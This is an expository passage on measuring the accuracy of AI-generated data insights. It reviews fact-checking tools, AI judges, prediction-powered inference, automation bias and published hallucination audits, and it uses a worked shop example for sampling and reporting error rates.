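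Seven of the agency's experts tested the system on 40 claims, after the researchers planted errors in about a quarter of them. In 20 minutes, the three experts working as usual averaged 7 claims checked, and the four using Scrutinizer averaged 23. The few wrong verdicts with Scrutinizer were all false alarms.

This is better evidence than the AggChecker study because professionals were doing the kind of work they normally do. But the test probably overstates the gain in speed. Scrutinizer had trained on all the agency's checked claims, apparently including those in the test, and the test used only claims with the ten most common formulas. In a simulation that started with no earlier checks, the time three people needed for the whole report fell from 4.1 weeks to 1.7 weeks.

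*CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) uses language models to write the queries. The program hides the claimed number from the model, because a model given "two fatal accidents" may write a query that simply returns 2. The program tries cheap methods first and moves to more expensive ones if the query's result is far from the number in the text.

Jayasekara and Trummer tested CEDAR on AggChecker's 392 claims, again without human help. The published percentages for both programs are consistent with 48 wrong claims and 344 right ones, so the counts below are based on those totals.

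| | Wrong claims flagged, of 48 | Right claims flagged, of 344 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggChecker | 34 | 60 | 36% |
| CEDAR | 43 | 29 | 60% |

CEDAR missed far fewer errors, raised half as many false alarms, and cost less than 5 cents per claim. It used GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4, so a current model would probably do better.

Two features of CEDAR could mislead a reviewer. In its most expensive mode, the model uses a tool to check whether its query result matches the text, so it could keep changing a correct query until it finds a wrong one whose result matches. And if no method produces a query that runs, CEDAR marks the claim as correct, which makes unchecked claims look the same as confirmed ones. A tool for checking insights should label these claims "not checked" so that a person knows to look at them.

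### Linking numbers to the data

A simpler aid is to link each number to its source. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method in which the model writes the name of a data field where a number should go. For the shop, it would write that Demir placed an order for "amount of order 6", and a program would replace those words with 600. The model can't miscopy the number, and readers can hover over it to see which field it came from.

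Three of the researchers checked the links in 20 basketball summaries and found that more than 99% pointed to the right field. Links added afterwards, by searching the data for each number in the text, were right only 35% to 46% of the time, because many fields contain the same value. In the order table, for example, a 200 could be the amount of order 3, 5 or 7.

They then asked 60 people to decide whether basketball summaries were correct. Each person read four, two with links and two without. The researchers had created errors by replacing one field with another whose value differed by no more than 2. With links, people took 20% less time on average and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no better or worse at finding errors. The study used only wrong numbers, so it can't show whether links affect the detection of wrong names or misleading wording.

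A sentence can be wrong even when its link is correct, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge. In "Costa placed the largest order, at 600", the number can link to order 6, which is the largest order, but the reader still has to notice that the order belongs to Demir. "Sales fell to 1,300 in Q2" could have a correct link but the wrong verb. If the 2,800 linked to every amount behind it, each amount would be genuine, but orders 3 and 6 would appear twice. Links also can't reveal records that the model did not use.

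It helps if the link for a single value opens the whole row, including the customer's name. The link for a total should open the query and show how many rows went into the sum.

### How AI judges compare with people

An AI judge can assess any kind of claim, including those that can't be written as a query. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (March 2026), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues compared models with paid annotators at marking errors in texts. Some of the texts were weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that other models had written from data. Agreement between models and people was "only moderate", but both made mistakes at a similar rate.

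An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (2025), reports that the researchers hired the best 50 of 230 people who took a qualifying test, then reviewed some of the marks by hand. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks correct, compared with 45.3% of the people's marks on the data descriptions.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because the sample of 216 model marks also included a propaganda task and drew equally from every error category, so rare categories counted for more than they would in normal use. Still, the result shows that even selected annotators can be a poor standard for testing a judge. Only about half of the text in the models' correct marks overlapped with anything people had marked, so people had probably missed some real errors. A team that treated the human marks as correct would count the judge's marks on those errors as false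 alarms.

Some of the models' mistakes, such as marking rounded values as misleading, came from unclear rules. Others were misreadings, such as stating that the data contained no wind speeds when it did. In a smaller test, two models agreed less with people when the researchers removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt, so an AI judge should get the same written rules as human reviewers.

AI judges are attractive mainly because they cost less than people. Marking 1,000 data descriptions cost about $500 with people and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably more accurate.

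In the August 2026 study of enterprise analytics by Manoj and colleagues, three experts rescored 100 responses and gave them an average of 4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.52 from the AI judge. The study also reports that 93.0% of responses in its core tests were free of hallucinations, meaning factual claims that the query results did not support. That figure comes from the AI judge, and the study describes no human check of it.

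Even the gap in quality scores is uncertain. The judge's 4.52 is its average over 205 core tests. Over all 260 analytical tests, from which the experts' sample seems to come, the judge averaged 4.38, the same as the experts. A fair comparison would use the judge's and the experts' scores for the same 100 responses.

The hallucination check also can't detect a wrong query, because it compares the response with whatever the query returned. If a wrong query returns 2,800, a sentence that reports 2,800 will still pass. Manoj and colleagues tested the queries separately and found 243 of 260 correct.

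### False alarms and missed errors

An audit from November 2026 shows how often an AI judge's flags can be wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the answers by comparing each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines, and flagged 606 claims over repeated runs. The researchers checked all 606, and a practising doctor confirmed the ones they considered hallucinations.

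| Result of the audit | Flags |
|---|---|
| True hallucination, which contradicts the guidelines | 284 |
| The checker's own error, because the claim agrees with the guidelines | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
| Based on a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

Only 47% of the 606 flags were true hallucinations. The flags came from 160 different claims, many of them flagged repeatedly, and 59 of those claims were hallucinations. The 47% figure may not carry over to structured data because the claims were checked against guidelines. Deciding whether a recommendation applies to a particular group of patients takes more interpretation than comparing two totals in a table.

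Acting on false alarms can introduce errors. In this system, a model automatically rewrote the flagged claims and introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the audit counted in the final answers. An editor should confirm a flag against the records before changing the text.

Reviewing only the claims that an AI judge flags reveals its false alarms but not the errors it failed to flag. Suppose two judges each check a different set of 1,000 claims, and each flags 80, 50 of them correctly. One judge misses 5 errors and the other misses 200. A person who reviews only the flags will find 30 false alarms from each judge and conclude that they are equally good.

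To look for missed errors, Masimov and colleagues had the doctor review 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The sample consisted of all 11 claims that a second, stronger model had disputed and 89 drawn at random from those it had also accepted. Three of the 11 and two of the 89 were wrong. After weighting the two groups, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

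The system had accepted 14,274 claims, so at that rate about 452 of them would be wrong, which is more than the 284 hallucinations it caught. On these figures, the checker's sensitivity was only about 39%. This estimate is rough because the doctor found just five errors. Given the interval for the error rate among accepted claims, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

The second model was useful for deciding where to look for errors. Among the accepted claims, 27% of those it disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. Agreement between the models was less informative, because the second model, given the same passages, repeated 113 of the first one's 235 false alarms.

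### Combining human and AI verdicts

To estimate an error rate, a team can run the judge on every claim and have people check a random subset. It then combines the two:

estimated error rate = judge's rate on all claims + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the subset

A verdict of "wrong" counts as 1 and a verdict of "right" counts as 0. Suppose the judge flags 8% of the shop's 10,000 claims as wrong. In a random subset of 300, it flags 7%, while people find that 10% are wrong. The average difference is 3 percentage points, so the estimated error rate for all 10,000 claims is 8% + 3%, or 11%.

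The 10% that people found is also a valid estimate. But the judge flagged a smaller share of claims in the subset than overall, which suggests the subset happened to contain slightly fewer errors than the rest. Combining the people's and the judge's verdicts corrects for this.

Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. With a large enough subset, it works even if the judge is biased, because the human verdicts measure the bias. It helps more when the judge's verdicts closely follow the human ones. The table gives two ways of reaching the same 7% and 10% in a subset of 300, with approximate 95% intervals.

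| | Better judge | Worse judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims that the judge flags | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong claims that it misses | 12 | 24 |
| Right claims that it flags | 3 | 15 |
| Interval from human verdicts alone | 6.6% to 13.4% | 6.6% to 13.4% |
| Interval from the combined estimate | 8.5% to 13.5% | 6.9% to 15.1% |

With the better judge, the estimate is as precise as if people had checked about 550 claims, but with the worse judge it is less precise than an estimate from the human verdicts alone. More advanced versions of the formula avoid most of this loss by giving a weak judge less weight.

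As a rule of thumb, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests using an AI judge if the squared correlation between its verdicts and human verdicts is at least 0.4, and not using it if the figure is below 0.2. The figure is about 0.48 for the better judge in the table and 0.03 for the worse one.

The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels. Fifteen is far too few for insights. If 5% of claims are wrong, a subset of 15 will contain no errors 46% of the time, and people will learn almost nothing about which errors the judge misses.

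The paper also warns against comparing systems on raw judge scores, even when people have confirmed that the judge agrees with human reviewers. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect. One likely reason is that a very consistent judge has little random error to obscure a small bias, such as favouring longer or more confident reports, so the bias looks like a real difference between the systems. A team comparing two systems should therefore have people check a subset of each system's reports and correct the two rates separately.

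The subset has to include both flagged and unflagged claims. If people check only flagged claims, they can find false alarms but not errors the judge missed, so the formula can only lower the 8%. The formula also assumes the human verdicts are correct. If reviewers miss some errors, the combined estimate will usually be too low as well, and the team still has to correct for the reviewers' sensitivity, the share of errors they catch.

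### When reviewers defer to AI

People who see an AI judge's verdict first may accept it without checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the report, the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

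In a recent experiment that closely resembles checking insights, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value "according to the AI", and people had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves to control the errors.

| Error in the suggested value | People who caught it |
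|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A value that broke the rules for what to report | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. They required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company. For the shop, the equivalent error would be a total that includes the wrong orders, which a reviewer can't detect just by finding the same number in the table.

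Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was about the same. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics. A bonus of only 75 pence for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have missed without one. It does suggest that approving a claim should take as much work as rejecting it. A checking form could ask reviewers to enter the figure they found in the records for every claim, including those they approve.

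Experts may defer less to AI when they do their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing realistic tasks, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the task. The energy experts who used Scrutinizer fit this pattern. They approved none of the planted errors they judged, but there were only four of them.

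It is still safer for reviewers to record their own verdicts before they see the judge's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. In one experiment whose data it uses, ChatGPT identified 90% of false news headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false. Anyone who relied on its advice would have doubted most of the true headlines.

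Working separately also suits an editor who is correcting a single report. The editor can check the claims first, then open the judge's flags and look up each disagreement in the records.

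## What published checks found, and how far the results carry

Researchers who check AI-written text against its source report results ranging from 98% of facts being correct to half of all summaries being faulty. Much of the difference comes from how they count, so a published rate means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

Song and colleagues report that in early 2024, Kasner and Dušek found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts that small open models wrote from data. Newer models have long since replaced those, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

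### Seven checks

Some newer checks used documents instead of tables. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps Portuguese officials review claims for home energy grants. GPT-4o reads the invoices and certificates that applicants upload. A program then compares the details with the application form and marks each field as fine or as needing a manual check. In a test on 200 applications, 88% of about 7,000 fields were right.

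*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) describes a much smaller check, in which three raters judged ten summaries that GPT-4o mini had written from the catalogue data of search results. They rated five correct, four partially correct and one incorrect.

Yang, Deng and Kan report the highest figure, 98.2% factuality, for *KAHAN*, a system that writes market reports from tables of prices. No person checked the reports for factuality. GPT-4o mini split them into single facts and checked each one against figures from scripts and against articles from Wikipedia's finance category. Two finance professionals read 30 sets of reports, but they only ranked them by usefulness for investment decisions.

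GPT-4o scored even higher, 99.7%, when it wrote the reports from a simple prompt without KAHAN. That may be because those reports made fewer statements about causes, which are harder to confirm than figures such as closing prices. In a sample of 30, they averaged 1.5 such statements, compared with 4.9 in KAHAN's reports.

The largest check was mostly automatic. In a preprint from August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied an AI tool built into the patient records of seven hospitals. According to *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an account of the preprint by the health AI company Yesil Science, an AI detector split 671 of the tool's summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. Doctors checked the detector's labels on 295 units from five other summaries and agreed with 97% of them.

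Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The doctors disagreed with the detector on about nine units, which could be false alarms or missed errors. If the detector were wrong on 3% of all units, the true rate could be from about 9% to 15%. The 3% is also uncertain because it comes from only five summaries.

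| Check | Data | Unit counted | Sample | Who judged | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Weather, ice hockey, phones, charts, people and places | Errors per text | 240 texts by four kinds of model | Three of the project's researchers | Contradicted, unsupported, misleading or badly written content, but not omissions | 0.8 to 2.6 errors per text |
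| *Generative AI for Analysts* | Equity research reports | Segment | 198 segments | Two students | Any wrong or missing item | 73% fully correct |
| Marques and colleagues | Grant forms and invoices | Field | About 7,000 fields from 200 applications | Not stated | Missed discrepancies, false alarms, misread files and minor slips | 88% correct |
| Sánchez Pérez and colleagues | Six databases | Claim, averaged per insight | 321 claims from six methods | The researchers | False claims, with partial credit for lists | Scores in a chart only |
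| Yang and colleagues (KAHAN) | Market prices | Single fact | Reports for a test set of 460 | GPT-4o mini | Facts that neither scripts nor Wikipedia supported | 98.2% supported |
| Yesil Science (hospital tool) | Patient records | Small unit of content | 40,452 units from 671 summaries | An AI detector | What the detector took for a hallucination | 11.8% flagged |
| *AI Overviews in Academic Search* | Catalogue data | Summary | 10 summaries | Three raters | Unsupported content, guesses and omitted results | 5 of 10 correct |

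For the 58 summaries and answers in which Sánchez Pérez and colleagues found no hallucinations, the 95% Wilson interval still reaches 6%.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The choice of unit alone can change a result a great deal, so the last column doesn't show that KAHAN is the most accurate system. In the finance study, a segment failed if the model got a single item wrong or left one out, and 27% of segments failed. Taking the higher of the two students' counts for each segment and category, 105 items were wrong or missing, equal to about 7% of the 1,580 sources, topics and methods the model listed.

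The choice of reviewer mattered too. One student approved 157 segments (79%) and the other 182 (92%), and the 73% is the share that both approved. These counts imply that the students' rejections had only four segments in common. Chance alone would produce about three, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.03. One student marked 45 topics as wrong and the other three. According to *Generative AI for Analysts*, most disagreements concerned ambiguous cases, such as whether COVID's effect on a company is a topic about the company or about the wider economy.

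The 95% Wilson interval for 145 correct segments in 198 is 67% to 79%, but it doesn't account for disagreement about what counts as correct. The second student's 92% is far outside it. Better instructions would probably have improved this estimate more than a larger sample would have.

Definitions also differ between studies. The raters of the search summaries marked a summary as inaccurate if it left out one of the results, whereas Song and colleagues told their annotators to ignore omissions. The low hallucination rates in DDR-Bench cover only true facts that did not follow from the data. Marques and colleagues use "false positive" for a real discrepancy that their system missed, which most people would call a false negative.

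They also report that reviewers could skip the manual check for 76% of fields. This seems inconsistent with the 88%, because their definition of a field that needs no manual check includes every correct one. The 76% may be an average over sections of the form that gives short sections as much weight as long ones, but a reader can't tell without the counts.

Researchers also chose what to check in different ways. Marques and colleagues spread their 200 applications evenly across the types of home improvement. If each of the five types supplied a fifth of the sample, insulation and water-saving work made up 40% of it, although they account for less than 2% of real applications. The 88% could therefore be too high or too low for the whole programme.

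Song and colleagues chose inputs on which an AI judge had already found errors, so that annotators would see every type of error. They looked first at errors by the large model in their comparison, which probably made that model look worse than it was. On ice hockey, it averaged 0.42 errors per text in the human check but 0.02 on the full test set, as counted by the AI judge. Part of that gap may be due to the different judges. Averaged over all five kinds of data, a much smaller model made very slightly fewer errors per text than the large one in the human check (0.77 against 0.79), but the large model made fewer on the full test set, according to the AI judge's counts.

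Even a comparison within one study needs care, although all the models there had the same inputs and annotators. Comparisons between studies need more care because the tasks also differ. For example, copying an invoice number is easier than summarising years of medical notes. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not combine their results into one rate because the designs, models, settings, measures and definitions of hallucination varied too much.

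### What a good result covers

Suppose the shop's team draws 300 claims, each from a different report, and finds 6 wrong. The 95% interval for the claim error rate is 0.9% to 4.3%. If the reviewers missed no errors, this is good evidence of how often one system (a particular model, prompt and set of tables) made what the team's own rules count as errors over one quarter.

A check's result is much weaker evidence about the same system with a new model or prompt. Yang, Deng and Kan tested each of three models in three ways, and the table gives the share of facts that their automatic check marked as unsupported.

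| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | KAHAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.3% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The step-by-step prompt removed most of Llama's errors but tripled GPT-4o's. KAHAN reduced Llama's errors compared with the simple prompt but more than doubled Qwen's. The individual rates depend on GPT-4o mini's judgment, but it checked all nine combinations, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be an accident. A team that changes its prompt can't assume the old error rate still holds, even if the same change helped another team.

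The number of errors also depends on the kind of data. In the human check by Song and colleagues, a small model without extra training averaged 1.1 errors per description of a person or place and 3.9 per weather forecast.

A change to the database can make an AI system's results wrong even if nobody changes the system. For example, a query that joins orders to parcels gives the right totals until the shop starts splitting deliveries. A new column or a renamed status can cause similar errors.

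Checking a claim against the records can't reveal errors in the records themselves. If a clerk entered Demir's order of 60 as 600, the table would support the claim that Demir placed the largest order, and a careful reviewer would approve it. The reviewer would need an outside source, such as the invoice or a bank statement, to find the mistake.

A claim error rate also doesn't count omissions. The hospital tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of a patient's notes, though it may have missed far less than 94% of the information because notes can repeat one another. Missing details are the main concern in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), a synopsis of a study covering 384 discharges.

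Reviewers won't notice a bad definition if they and the model both follow it. In a second Portuguese programme, which funds businesses that want to expand abroad, Marques and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same guidelines as the human reviewers. This is sensible, since it's unfair to judge a model by rules it never received. But if the shop's guidelines leave out delivery fees that its accountant includes, reviewers who follow them will approve totals that the accountant finds too low.

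A sample of a few hundred claims will probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000, even if that error is severe. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object more broadly to relying on a single rate. They tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics and sorted the unsupported content by severity. For example, an invented treatment protocol could lead a dentist to harm a patient, while an invented citation probably would not.

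### Repeating the check

A team can extend a result for as long as the system runs by checking a new sample every month or quarter, provided conditions stay the same. Two errors in 100 claims give an interval of 0.6% to 7.0% for the error rate, and four such quarters, with 8 errors in 400 claims, narrow it to 1.0% to 3.9%.

The team can combine results from different quarters only if the model, prompt, table layout and kinds of question have stayed the same. Otherwise, it should report each quarter separately. A provider may update a hosted model, so the team should record the exact version each time.

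The checking also has to stay the same, including the rules for splitting and judging claims, how the sample is drawn and the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the true error rate stays at 4%, but the reviewers get bored and their sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. The measured rate will fall from 3.2% to 2%, and the system will seem to have improved. Seeding errors in every round would help the team notice the drop in sensitivity.

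Monitoring can also be slow to detect a real change. Suppose the claim error rate is normally 2%, the team checks 100 independent claims a month, and five or more errors trigger an investigation. If the rate jumps to 5%, the chance of an investigation is 56% in the first month and 92% within three months. If the rate never changes, the team still has a 47% chance of at least one needless investigation in a year. Larger samples help with both problems but require more checking.

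For the same reason, finding no significant change is weak evidence of stability. In the finance study, the model got 70.6% of segments from 2023 reports fully right and 77.8% of those from 2024. *Generative AI for Analysts* concludes that accuracy does not appear to drift. But the percentages imply only about 126 segments from 2023 and 72 from 2024, so the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 5-point fall to a 20-point rise.

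Few edits to a system's reports could mean either that the system is accurate or that its editors have stopped checking. Edit counts alone therefore can't show whether a system is accurate, though some teams will be tempted to rely on them because collecting them takes no extra work. In the Portuguese business programme, the average similarity between reviewers' summaries and the model's was 0.77 when reviewers wrote without AI and 0.99 when they had the tool's help, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. Marques and colleagues take this as a gain in alignment and consistency. It may be, but reviewers could also have kept most of what the tool gave them, right or wrong.

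Evidence from people who did not use the tool is more convincing. In the home energy programme, the share of applicants who appealed against a decision fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the AI system was introduced. Another change at the same time may explain the fall, but the applicants had no reason to agree with the AI.

A full new check is worth doing after a change of model, prompt, table layout or definition, and when people start asking the system new kinds of questions. After a minor change, the team can first rerun perhaps 50 questions with known answers. This is quick and may reveal a broken query, but it can't replace checking a fresh random sample.

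Repeated sampling also doesn't remove the need for an editor to check a rewritten report. When the hospital tool wrote a second version of a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 38% of 385 pairs, according to Yesil Science.

### Reporting the result

A published check should report more than a percentage, so that readers can find mistakes in it. The finance study does this better than most. It reports how many segments each student approved and how many both approved, so readers can work out that the students hardly agreed.

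It also helps to say plainly how thorough a check was. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes AI agents that keep a review of research on human-AI collaboration up to date. After finishing the system, the researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call "a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study". They also had Claude Fable 5.1 audit 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper, and the disagreements came from papers it could not open. Reporting those papers as "not checked" would be clearer.

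The shop's statement could look like this, with invented figures:

The team checked sales reports that the system wrote between 1 July and 30 September 2026 with model version 3.1, prompt 14 and the table layout of 1 July. There were 1,000 reports with ten claims each, and a program drew 300 reports at random and then one claim from each. Ana and Ben separately checked all 300 claims against a copy of the order and parcel tables dated 1 October. Under version 2 of the team's rules, a claim is wrong if the records contradict it or do not support it. Chris rechecked every claim that either of them had flagged, without seeing their verdicts. Nine claims were wrong, or 3.0% (95% interval 1.6% to 5.6%). Four gave wrong totals or averages, two credited an amount to the wrong customer, and three gave a cause that the records do not support. Ana and Ben together also found 24 of 30 errors that the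 team had planted in other claims. If they found real errors at the same rate, the true error rate is about 3.8%, with a rough interval of 2% to 7%. The team also checked all 120 claims that a customer had stopped buying, because managers may close accounts based on them, and corrected the one that was wrong. In 40 randomly chosen reports, it looked for five facts that it had listed in advance and found 148 of the 200. These results do not cover other models, prompts or table layouts, and nobody checked the order table against invoices. The team will repeat the check in January, or sooner if the system changes. The attached folder contains the 300 claims, the code that drew them, the rules, the dated tables, every reviewer's first verdict, the planted errors and the query behind each verdict.
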